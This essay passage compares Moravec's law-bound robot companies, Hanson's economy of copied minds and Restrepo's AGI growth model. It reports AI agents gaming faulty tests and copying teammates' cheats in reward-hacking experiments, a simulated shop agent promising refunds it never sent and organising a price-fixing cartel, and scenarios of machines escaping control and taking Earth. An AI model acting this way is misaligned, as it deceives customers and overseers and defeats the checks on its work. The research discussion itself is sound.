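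In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a very small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from a partner company, Andon Labs, filled the fridge. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to people who talked it into them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

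Later in 2025, newer models with better tools ran shops in three cities and mostly made a profit. They were less competent with the law, though they seem to have overlooked laws rather than set out to break them. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date until somebody pointed out that the United States had banned onion futures in 1958. They also offered a man a security guard job for less than California's minimum wage.

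In early 2026 Andon Labs reported a more worrying fault. It had put Claude Opus 4.6 in charge of a simulated vending machine for a simulated year, with instructions to do whatever it took to make money. The model earned more than any before it, but it also promised refunds that it never sent and, when it had rivals, persuaded them to fix prices. Andon Labs suspected that the model had detected the simulation, so it might have treated real customers better. Stronger models released since then should lose less money, but this model organised a cartel even though it was the most profitable up to that point, and Moravec's anti-trust clauses would have to stop companies far cleverer than it.

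### Companies that police one another

Moravec expected that accidents or human malice would occasionally produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals. Every company's built-in law would therefore include police clauses requiring it to refuse to trade with lawbreakers and, if necessary, to attack them. Anti-trust clauses would make any company that grew too large split into competing ones, so that no rogue company could be stronger than all its neighbours.

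Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He thought everything would depend on how well people wrote the laws, and that writing them would occupy the best minds of the century.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence on what AI systems do when one of them breaks a rule in front of the others. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that gamed the test, which its instructions forbade.

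Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When that record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid's test of an inspector is the most relevant here because Moravec's police would reject the cheat. A second AI read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record, 59 (about a third) copied it, even though the record nearly always marked it as rejected. One likely reason is that they had seen a method there that worked.

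Warnings worked better. When one agent in a team cheated, 61 of 80 others followed, but only 12 did after an honest agent posted a warning, and only 2 after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted. In that case 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. An outlaw that got past the first inspection would therefore be far harder to contain.

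Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in every network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment, however, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation.

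Vaid's inspector rejected cheats without punishing anyone, and an agent that cheated successfully got only a pass. One of Moravec's robot companies could get rich by cheating, but it could also lose its suppliers or cease to exist. The agents in each of Vaid's networks were also copies of one model. Moravec counted on splitting up large companies to keep them diverse, but five companies that run the same model will probably fall for the same trick.

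In one result that supports Moravec, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A rule that a company has truly internalized could stop it from cheating even when its neighbours do, which is the purpose of built-in law. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Nobody yet knows how to predict in which settings a model will stay honest.

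### Voters and the companies that study them

In Moravec's scenario, voters' main job is to make sure the companies keep supporting them. The voters are also the customers. Ordinary goods will be too cheap to bring in much profit, so companies will have to keep inventing things people did not know they wanted. To do this, they will build ever more accurate models of human psychology. Moravec writes that the companies will peer into people's minds and steer them with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers".

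Moravec raises this when discussing consumers and does not apply it to voters. But if a company can work out which song will make a man cry, it can probably also work out how to make him vote for lower company taxes.

Built-in law could forbid companies to meddle in politics, but it would be much harder to forbid effects that no company intended. Suppose each company notices only that contented customers buy more, and supplies entertainment that keeps them contented. Fewer people vote and hardly anyone reads the proposed changes to corporate law, though no company has broken a rule. People would also get much of their advice from the machines. Moravec told Platt that a fourth-generation household robot would explain to its owner why he shouldn't do something he wanted to do, "because it loves you". An owner who asked the robot about a tax on robot makers would be getting advice from a product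 of the companies that would pay the tax.

Moravec could reply that voters do not need to watch the companies closely, because the companies want to obey the law. That works as long as the law is right. But by his own account the law will need tuning, and voters who need a company's help to understand an amendment do not control it. They could keep their vote, income and comfort and still be disempowered. They might do better to write their pension into the law at the start and make that part very hard to change. Companies would then have less to gain by persuading them later, but voters would be stuck with any mistake they had made.

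### How companies and people become Exes

The companies move into space because voters put high taxes on large and dangerous plants, while competition for jaded customers requires enormous research projects. Space has plenty of sunlight and no people living nearby. A company could send a small "seed" of machines to an asteroid, where they would turn the local rock into a research station of almost any size. The station would send product designs back to Earth and receive reports of what had sold.

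A station whose parent company stays in business still has reason to care about customers on Earth. If the parent goes bankrupt, the station has no customers, pays no taxes and answers to nobody. Moravec described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Its built-in law would remain for a while, but little of it would apply on an asteroid with no people, and the station would keep rewriting its own software without voters to direct it.

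Moravec's economy would produce such orphaned stations all the time, because competition is meant to put companies out of business. Lawmakers could require every station to shut itself down when its parent company failed, and companies that would obey the law even if it ended them should accept that. But the shutdown would have to work every time, since a single surviving station could build more.

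People can leave Earth too. Moravec worried that a human who became a powerful machine would be dangerous, because corporate law does not bind humans. People on Earth could therefore improve their health, looks and intelligence only within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up their pension, vote, police protection and right to live on Earth in exchange for enough money to set up a home in space. Voters might let them leave behind a copy altered to prefer staying.

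In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) explained why some people would go. He saw little point in a very long life spent "staring stupidly" at machines while they described their discoveries in baby talk.

Moravec called both kinds of emigrant Exes, for ex-companies and ex-humans. They would swap designs until nobody could tell which had been companies and which had been humans. Some would defend territory near the planets and others would leave for the stars. They would trade and merge, and some parts of large Exes would break away and live as parasites. If an Ex fell behind, another would probably take its matter, its energy and any useful thoughts. People who left Earth late would be easy prey and, as a review of *Robot* in Analog (1999) remarks, would have to move fast. Moravec compared them to newly hatched turtles scrambling down a beach under hungry birds.

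### Constitutions

Exes would improve by rebuilding themselves rather than by having offspring. The changes would be as large as the switch from stone bridges to iron ones, in which engineers kept the arch. Exes would still make mistakes, because no mind can foresee what more complex minds will do. Those that made bad enough mistakes would die, so selection would continue even among beings that design themselves.

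Moravec thought an Ex that changed so often would need some stable part. It might divide its mind into a detailed design, which it altered constantly, and a constitution of general principles, which it rarely changed or questioned. Occasionally an Ex would amend its constitution or copy part of another's. Bad constitutions would die out with their owners, while good ones spread. He expected constitutions to become both "the DNA and the moral code" of the world after biology.

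Moravec was hopeful about how the Exes, the former companies and former humans that leave Earth, would behave. He thought ex-companies would probably keep much of corporate law, and he saw no reason why an ex-human would choose to become a psychopath. Reputation would also discourage cheating. An Ex could remember its dealings with billions of others, whereas a person can keep up relationships with only about two hundred. Because Exes would also be immortal, a cheat would soon have trouble finding anyone willing to deal with it.

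The argument about reputation works well for dealings between Exes, which can trade with and harm each other. It is much weaker for their treatment of people, who by then would have little to offer them. Exes might judge one another by how they treated the weak, since a machine that consumed its makers might also consume its partners. But human businesses don't judge each other that way, and a bank will lend to a pig farmer without worrying that he slaughters pigs.

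### What protects Earth

Moravec gave conflicting accounts of Earth's future. In 1993 he suggested that the companies' police clauses could grow into a planetary defence. According to Booklist (1998), *Robot* has the Exes colonise space while Earth remains a nature refuge. But in 1995 he told Platt that the machines in space would develop faster than those on Earth and would eventually want the planet for themselves. He did not think humanity would last long after that, and expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, "tame" superintelligences protect people "for a while", and the future belongs to the "wild" ones.

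The pessimistic version fits the rest of the scenario better. Earth's defenders would be companies that pay taxes, spend their effort on entertaining people and have to split when they grow too big. The Exes would have none of these burdens. Even a small difference in growth rates compounds, as it did for the two companies whose rates differed by three points, and Moravec's scenario spans centuries. The defenders could build large forces in space to keep pace, but those forces would be as dangerous as the Exes if they were orphaned.

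Distance would protect Earth for a time. The machines might also spare it because it catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so they would lose almost nothing by using only the rest. But no single owner would make that decision. Moravec told Platt that the swarm would use all the available solar energy, and if the machines were competing, someone would have to stop all the others from taking Earth's share. The only reason he gives any machine to do so is a historian's interest in its origins.

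### From matter to thought

The Exes closest to the Sun would eventually run out of room. Moravec told Blair that machines with neighbours on every side could compete only by thinking better, so a lump of matter would be more useful to them as a computer than as a tool. The interior would turn into almost pure computation, which he called a cyberspace, while robots at the edge kept expanding into new territory.

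In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) estimated how many people such a place could hold. He put a human mind at 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and a person with a body and surroundings at a thousand times as much. A city of a million people would then take 10<sup>24</sup> bits. The solar system has about 10<sup>56</sup> atoms, and if every hundred of them stored one bit, it could hold 10<sup>30</sup> cities, far more than the number of stars in the visible universe.

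The estimate is generous. Nearly all those atoms are in the Sun, and machines that kept the Sun as their power supply could use only about a thousandth of them. The estimate also covers only storing the cities, not the energy needed to run them. Still, a thousandth of 10<sup>30</sup> is an enormous number of cities, so neither correction weakens his point much.

Moravec thinks people could move into cyberspace as copies of their minds but would do badly there. Everyone would have to earn the memory and computing time they used, and a human mind would spend much of its income on simulating a body and turning data into things it could see and touch. He compares such a person to someone in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To save money, the person might drop the simulated body, then the parts of the mind that served it, and then replace slow habits of thought with better ones bought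 from AIs. Each step would make sense, but Moravec accepts that the resulting mind would no longer be human.

Moravec thought ordinary humans might also survive as memories. The superminds would occasionally think about the past, and a powerful enough mind could recall a person in such detail that the person would be alive inside the memory. Even if the superminds gave this a tiny fraction of their effort, they would replay human history many times over. In an excerpt from his book in progress, printed with Blair's interview, the expanding cyberspace memorises everything it swallows, and the inhabitants carry on as if nothing had happened. Moravec concluded that people living today are almost certainly in such a replay.

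Copying a living world while taking it apart may be possible in principle, but bringing back people who died long before would be much harder. Moravec told Platt that the machines could do it by tracing atomic events backwards in time. But some of the evidence is lost for good, because light that bounced off Samuel Butler in 1863 has been travelling away from Earth ever since and nothing can catch up with it. The machines would have to guess what was missing, and Moravec expected some of the replays to be "artistically enhanced".

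A host could pause, edit or delete even a perfect copy. *Pigs in Cyberspace* describes an economy in which anything that cannot pay for its memory space shrinks and disappears. A simulated village could keep its space only if a larger mind found it interesting.

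## Hanson's economy of copied minds

Moravec described an economy of machines but never put it into equations. Robin Hanson, the economist who in 1998 had disputed Moravec's view of computing power, wrote the equations in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). His model applies to any machine that can do a person's job, but he has written most about emulations of human brains, which he first called uploads and later ems.

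### From helping workers to replacing them

Hanson expected computers both to give people more work and to take work away, just as carriages gave horses more work and cars later took it away. In his model, the jobs in an economy complement one another, so doing one job better makes the others more valuable. Software that does structural calculations lets an architect design more buildings, which makes her time worth more, but it also replaces the engineer who used to do the calculations.

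Computers start with the jobs in which people have the smallest advantage over them, and take on others as they get cheaper. They raise most people's wages while they do only a few jobs, but once they do most jobs, few workers remain to benefit. Hanson ranks jobs by the size of people's advantage, and supposes that it is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines would go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three quarters in just four years.

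After that, wages follow the price of computers, because an employer can buy a machine instead of hiring a person. Suppose the machine costs $100,000 and loses value at a rate of 35% a year, because computer prices are halving every two years. Investors who could earn 45% elsewhere will buy it only if it brings in $80,000 a year. Two years later, an equally good machine costs $50,000 and has to bring in only $40,000 a year, so nobody will pay a person more than that for the same work.

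### Growth of 45% a year

Hanson's equation for the growth rate of the economy, *g*, is:

*g* = (*a* + α*h* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ)

Here *a* is the growth rate of general technology, *h* is the growth rate of the human population, and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall. α, β and γ are the shares of human labour, other capital and computers. A share of 0.5 for capital means 1% more capital gives 0.5% more output.

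Hanson sets the shares at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. Technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 35%. The top of the fraction comes to 2.07% and the bottom to 0.48, so the economy grows by 4.3% a year.

When machines can do any human job, labour's share of 0.25 moves to computers, raising theirs to 0.27. The top of the fraction rises to 10.4%, because cheaper computers now also mean cheaper workers. The bottom falls to 0.23, because the economy can now use its extra output to make workers as well as things for workers to use. Growth rises to 45% a year.

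| Who does the work | Labour share | Computer share | Growth a year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with help from computers | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines, except in a few human jobs | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines only | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |

The middle row allows for customers who want a real person to serve them, perhaps for status. Human wages then rise with the economy. If labour's share dropped overnight from 25% to 5%, wages would fall by four fifths, but at this growth rate they would recover within six years.

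The result depends on computer prices continuing to fall. If they halved every five years instead of every two, growth in the machine economy would be about 21%. The result depends even more on where technological progress comes from. In another version of Hanson's model, technology improves with experience of production. Lowering labour's share from 0.25 to 0.241 in that version cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth speeds up without limit. Hanson took this as a sign that his main estimate was cautious, but such sensitivity to a small change is also a reason not to trust the exact figure.

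Hanson's predicted dates have been inaccurate. He separately extrapolated from past growth and expected the world economy to begin doubling every year or two around 2025, though he stressed the uncertainty. The world economy grew by about 3% in 2025.

### Poor machines and rich owners

In the model, investors keep buying machine workers as long as each one earns more than it costs to make and run. Each new machine lowers wages a little, until another would earn only what it costs. When computers get cheaper, investors start buying again. With Hanson's figures, output grows by 45% a year and the number of machines by about 80%. After ten years the economy is 90 times as large but has 2,900 times as many machines, so output per machine has fallen to one thirty-second of its starting level.

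Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about people in 1798. He expected the population to grow until most people had barely enough to live on. Economies have since grown faster than populations, partly because a new worker takes about twenty years to raise. But a factory can make machine workers as fast as somebody will pay for them.

People can still get rich, because unlike horses they can own the machines. Suppose a woman earns $50,000 in wages and $5,000 from investments on the day machines can do her job. Ten years later the job pays about $1,600. If she has reinvested enough to keep the same share of the world's capital, her investments bring in about $450,000. A neighbour with the same job and no investments would earn only the $1,600.

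Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, summed up Hanson's forecast in *What the Future Holds* (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that growing populations make people richer. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* pointed out that the forecast is really Karl Marx's, with plenty for capital and subsistence for labour. A reader commenting at Econlib (2011) added that rents would soar, so even people with some savings could struggle if they had no land.

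### The lawyer who agrees to be copied

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson explained how wages would fall in a world of copied people. To make an upload, engineers would model the small parts of a brain, such as cells and synapses, and record how those parts connect in one person. They would not need to know how the whole brain thinks. Similarly, a programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new type of computer without understanding how the program works.

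Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy could start work at once, without a childhood or law school, though it might have to repay a loan for its computer and body. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. If she keeps agreeing, lawyers' wages keep falling until she would rather not make another copy. Even if most lawyers refuse from the start, a few who accept are enough to lower wages to about the least that any lawyer will take. A large fraction of contract lawyers are then copies of the same person.

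Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people who enjoy life even when it is hard, since their copies are the most likely to repay their loans. Hanson therefore expected uploads' values to evolve quickly. Uploads would give up any comfort that did not pay for itself, though they would not become as poor as possible, because exhausted workers produce less. Few would have children, who cost a great deal and take years to become useful. Uploads might come to think of a copy's death the way people think of being too drunk to remember a party.

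A family of copies could try to keep wages up by limiting its numbers, but this works only if no other family can learn the trade. Governments could forbid copying, but Hanson thought that some country would eventually allow it, and that the change would then be more sudden because computers would be cheaper.

### Life in the age of em

*The Age of Em* (2016) works out this society in detail, down to its plumbing. Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson put the odds of the whole forecast being accurate at less than one in a thousand.

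Most ems live and work in virtual reality, in a few very dense cities. Perhaps a fifth do physical tasks. Ems can run much faster than people. Hanson calculated in 1994 that an upload that thought and moved 260 times as fast as a person could have a body 7 millimetres tall. If it wanted familiar days and nights, its artificial sun would have to rise every five and a half minutes. Billions of such uploads could live in one high-rise building, if it had enough power and cooling.

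Ems earn little and work most of the time, but they need not suffer hunger, illness or dirt. They have excellent entertainment and can retire when younger copies outcompete them. Biological humans live far from the em cities, mostly on their investments. The era lasts only a year or two for biological humans, but fast ems live through thousands of years in that time.

People in this scenario are obsolete, and how much power they keep depends on their property. Hanson called them marginalised, but Caplan disputed the word in his review for Econlib (2016), because people who own nearly everything are "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, he asked whether anyone should pity General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling cars themselves. That is a fair point as long as shareholders can follow what their company does, but a company of ems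 would go through decades of history during an owner's two-week holiday.

### Successors or descendants

Hanson calls ems his readers' descendants. Caplan takes "descendants" to mean biological humans, as he believes almost everyone does, and he complained that the book hardly mentions them. Hanson answered that very little happens to biological humans during the em era. Caplan thought it bizarre to say this of people who become immensely rich almost overnight.

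Hanson and Caplan disagree more deeply about consciousness. Caplan doubts that a machine could feel anything, and compares a robot's wages to a toaster's bread. If he is right, a world of ems without humans would contain no conscious beings. Hanson tried to set the question aside. He wrote in 1994 that an upload must behave as if it has feelings, because it behaves like the person it copies, and that many people will believe it.

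If ems are conscious, they have a better claim to continue humanity than Moravec's Exes. An em remembers a human childhood, speaks a human language and may still miss its original's friends. But ems would continue only a few people. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job. Anyone who did not want many copies would leave what he called "a rich but marginalized lineage". The survivors would also change as lenders favoured the copies that asked for least. The first ems might be recognisable as particular people, but each round of selection would weaken the case for calling later ones a continuation.

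Hanson does not mind that change. He said in Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* in 2026 that he does not need the future to share his cultural values. He wants it to be large and full of lives about as meaningful as most human lives have been. He now also counts other kinds of AI among humanity's descendants.

### Whether ems would be docile

Caplan's most damaging objection is that employers, free to copy anyone, would choose the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics who serve without complaint. He also expected the law to treat ems as property, which would let owners threaten them with pain or deletion. If he was right, he said, at least 90% of the book's details were wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan lowered the figure to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 63%, or 31% without the disagreement about docility.

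Hanson replied that employers would copy the most productive people, and that those he knew were nothing like robots. Research on motivation also suggested that threats of pain help only with routine physical work. Caplan answered that this research studied workers who could quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they quickly built him a bomb under threat of death. Their case does not show that terror works in general, since they also had privileges and a cause. Hanson read about the history of slavery and found no support for Caplan's view, although *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) called some of Hanson's statements about that history simply wrong.

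In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson added that the first scans would destroy the brain. People would volunteer only if they regarded the em as a person and expected others to treat it decently, and without volunteers the first scans would be murder. The need for volunteers would protect the first ems, but perhaps not their copies. Hanson had warned in 1994 that a pirate who stole one copy could torture millions more into working as slaves.

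### Doubling every month

In *The Age of Em* the economy doubles every month, far faster than in the 2001 model, and would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. Hanson gives two reasons. The first is that a 3D printer can print half of its own parts in about three days, so if the other parts took ten times as long, it could copy itself in five weeks. The second is that farming and then industry each sped up growth enormously, and another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

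Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. A printer still needs a site, raw materials and planning permission. Hanson replied that people could have raised the same objection before farming or industry, and that ways were found round the obstacles. But as Caplan pointed out, faster growth multiplies the obstacles. A city that doubled every month would have to double its power stations twelve times in a year.

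Economists who take AI seriously also disagree about growth. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares the economy to a chain. Each task needs the others, so the slow ones that still depend on people limit overall growth. This effect is weaker in Hanson's model, which fixes the share of output that depends on each type of work, so keeping 5% for people lengthens his doubling time only from 18 months to 27. The economist Pascual Restrepo later based a model of wages on the difference between work that growth needs and work it can do without. Jones thinks that American growth per person, which has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years, might exceed 5% if AI eventually automated nearly all the slow tasks.

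That would already be more than Caplan thought likely, but at 5% a year, output takes 14 years to double. Anton Korinek, another economist, expects much faster growth. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports his warning that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. No economy has had machine workers in every job, so past growth cannot settle which forecast is right. Still, growth of 45% a year is much easier to reach than monthly doubling, which would require every obstacle to disappear at once. The argument about wages doesn't depend on either rate.

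### Would people keep their property?

People can live off their investments only as long as their shares and deeds remain valid in the machines' economy. In 1994 Hanson asked why short people do not revolt and kill all the tall ones. One reason is that blond people might be killed next, and another is that some of short people's best friends are tall. He thought that uploads who lived among people, and borrowed and traded through the same institutions, would refrain from revolt for similar reasons. *The Age of Em* adds that workers today do not rob retirees, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial system they all rely on.

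But workers today also expect to grow old, and no em expects to become a biological human. Hanson concedes this and replies that retired ems would be vulnerable too. That would protect humans only if ems believed that robbing humans would lead to robbing ems. In the 1930s the Nazis took the businesses and homes of German Jews while property law went on working for most other Germans. They could do so because they had set their victims apart from everyone else, and ems would find it much easier to set biological humans apart.

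Caplan challenged the same hope with a calculation. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in one human year, people would face a 40% risk every year. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee, which does not refute the calculation. Its weakness is that it assumes every generation runs the same independent risk. A custom of respecting human property might be more secure after fifty generations than when it was new, or ems might see it as outdated. Caplan did not expect a revolt, though, because he thought employers would have selected ems for docility.

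People could also lose their share of income without a revolt, and Hanson expects it to fall slowly. Retired people spend part of their returns, so their wealth would grow more slowly than the economy, just as Moravec's companies fall behind when they pay their owners. If their capital grew by 40% a year in an economy growing by 45%, their share would halve every 14 years.

Governments could tax uploads to support people who had lost their wages and owned nothing, and Hanson preferred this to a ban on copying. But he warned that especially heavy taxes might provoke uploads to rebel, and that if each copy is counted as a separate person, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also advised people to sell part of their future wages early and buy shares in mutual funds, because investors will pay very little for those wages once they expect wages to collapse.

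All these plans need working courts and governments, because a shareholder's claim is worthless if no court will enforce it. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the gains from AI could concentrate power enough to undermine vital political institutions.

### Trained AI came first

Hanson's scenario assumed that designing intelligence would be harder than copying it. He used to ask AI researchers how far their field had come towards human abilities in twenty years. They usually said 5% to 10% of the way, which implied a wait of two to four centuries. Training large models on text and computer-checked problems has since made that estimate obsolete. In 2026 he told Info-Tech that ems still had a "substantial chance" of being the first human-level AI, though he now feared they would take longer to arrive.

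That chance now looks small. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, whose median forecast for emulating a brain was about 2125 for a human and 2065 for a mouse. Only about 7% of those invited took part, so the dates are rough. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found that no method had recorded every signal of every neuron in any animal's brain. Mapping the wiring had become far cheaper, at roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion.

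The largest complete brain maps are still of insects. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, describe the first full map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. The company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body, which it called "very much a work-in-progress". The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks after Eon announced the result, other researchers made a virtual fly walk with a network based on a worm's brain. A virtual fly's ability to walk is therefore poor evidence that the model controlling it works like a fly's brain.

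Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the brain's inner workings. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer, but if you ask about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it will probably make up an answer. Stanford's planned "digital twin" of the human brain is also an AI model that will learn from about 14,000 hours of scans of roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such scans are too coarse to show single neurons.

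Hanson's argument about wages still holds for trained models, since developers can train a model once and run a million copies, as he imagined for ems. The argument is stronger for models in one respect, because developers do not have to find a lawyer who is willing to work for very little. A model costs its owner only the computers and power it uses. Jobs have also become vulnerable to automation in much the order he guessed in 1994, when he wrote that janitors would be safe for longer than programmers.

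Most of the society described in *The Age of Em* does not fit trained models, which have no human childhoods, clans or retirement plans. Caplan's docile worker is closer to what AI companies try to build, and Hanson's best reply to him no longer applies, because developers are not limited to the kinds of people who already exist. They can train for skill and obedience together, though they do not always get obedience, as when a model organised a price-fixing cartel in Andon Labs' simulation.

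Hanson's argument that human property would be safe relied on uploads having property and human friends to lose. AI models own nothing today and did not grow up with human friends. If they stay obedient, the threat to a small shareholder comes from the people who command them. If they do not, Hanson's example of short and tall people offers little reassurance.

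## Restrepo's economy that grows without human labour

In Hanson's model, wages keep falling as long as computers get cheaper. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, expects wages to settle at a steady level that is, on average, higher than before the machines arrived. Yet growth in his economy no longer depends on human work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

### Two premises

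Restrepo defines AGI as a recipe for turning compute into any kind of useful work. His first premise is that people will find this recipe, so that any job can be done with a finite amount of compute. That amount may be impractically large. The premise would hold even if replacing one hairdresser took a whole data centre. For physical jobs, he counts energy along with compute and assumes that computers can control whatever machinery the job needs.

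Restrepo's second premise is that compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. He cites estimates that all the world's computers together could do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 1980, 10<sup>18</sup> in 2007 and 10<sup>21</sup> by 2025, and that the total could reach 10<sup>54</sup> in the distant future.

The first premise looks weakest for work that people want from another person. Restrepo replies that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch. He imagines a system that matches the world's best therapists, knows its patient perfectly and never tires, and asks who would still insist on a human. In *Discussion*, their comments on his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) answer that a faster robot would not replace a sprinter, because spectators come to watch a human struggle. They add that this hardly damages the theory, since output can keep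 rising as long as machines do enough kinds of work.

### Work that growth needs

Bottleneck work is work without which an economy cannot keep growing. Unless people or machines do more and more of it, its value rises without limit. Restrepo suggests that it includes energy production, food, shelter, delivery, science, decision making, defence and policing. All other work is supplementary, and his examples include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics. An economy would eventually stall if it could never build another power station, but it would keep growing without any new string quartets, and concert tickets would rise in price only up to a point.

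Restrepo proves that compute eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people. Machines could do it, but workers are plentiful enough that their wages are low, and compute is more valuable elsewhere.

### From a product to a sum

At present, labour and machines make each other more productive. A crane needs a driver to lift anything, and it lets the driver lift far more than is possible by hand. In a standard model where labour earns 60% of income, output would fall by about a third if half of all workers stopped working.

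Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, the two contributions add instead. Suppose a woman can either translate, which would take a machine 2 units of compute, or tutor, which would take 10. If she tutors, she frees 10 units for other uses, and the economy gains exactly what it would gain from 10 more units of hardware. Restrepo can therefore count each worker as a quantity of compute. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output *Y* is:

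*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute needed to replace all the workers, and *A* is the output per unit of compute. Supplementary work that machines don't do adds another term, which is always smaller than the value of the compute that could replace that work.

Under this formula, the tutor earns $50 an hour if a unit of compute produces $5 worth of goods an hour. As in Hanson's model, she can't earn more than a machine would cost, and an employer who offered less would lose her to a competitor. People in jobs that firms don't automate earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs too.

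More compute does not lower the tutor's wage, because Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs doubles the output. Each new unit of compute is as useful as the last, so the tutor still earns $50 when the economy is a thousand times larger.

In an extended version of the model, compute also does scientific research, which raises the output from every unit. If compute grows by 20% a year and ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate, technology might improve by 10% a year and output grow by 30%. In the model, the tutor's wage would then rise by 10% a year, much more slowly than output. Restrepo finds that a growth explosion would require explosive growth in compute.

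### How small labour's share could become

Under the formula, labour's share of income is at most *H* / (*Q* + *H*). Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. If each of 8 billion people counts as 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, *H* is 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

| Compute (operations a second) | Highest possible labour share |
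|---|---|
| 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 50% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 7.4% |
| 10<sup>28</sup> | 0.8% |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 0.008% |

At 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, the ceiling is almost 100%, so it rules nothing out. Compute would have to double about 16 times to reach the first row, which would take 33 years at one doubling every two years. If a person is worth 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second instead, the ceiling at 10<sup>28</sup> is 44%, but another seven doublings would bring it below 1%. A bigger uncertainty is whether machines will need about as much compute as a brain to do the same job. If they need a thousand times as much, each person is worth a thousand times as many operations.

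Restrepo took his title from the results in the lower rows. If half of all workers quit when compute stood at 10<sup>28</sup>, output would fall by about 0.4%.

Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls, since 1% of 10,000 is more than 60% of 100. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that the labour share in all twelve industrialised countries they studied is still above the level at which wages would be highest. Their estimates come from a period when machines replaced people in some tasks but left them many others, so they provide little evidence about what happens when no tasks are left for people.

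### An island without AGI

Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than they did before AGI. Suppose 1% of workers, drawn proportionally from every trade, moved to an island and worked exactly as people did before AGI. With constant returns, they would produce 1% of what the old economy produced, enough to pay themselves the old wages. If the outside economy had been paying them less, their move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so wages outside must be at least as high as the old ones.

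The old economy in this proof has no compute. Thompson and colleagues object that today's workers already have partial automation, and that moving from that to full automation might not benefit them. They note that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Taxi drivers who knew every street, for example, lost much of their advantage to satellite navigation.

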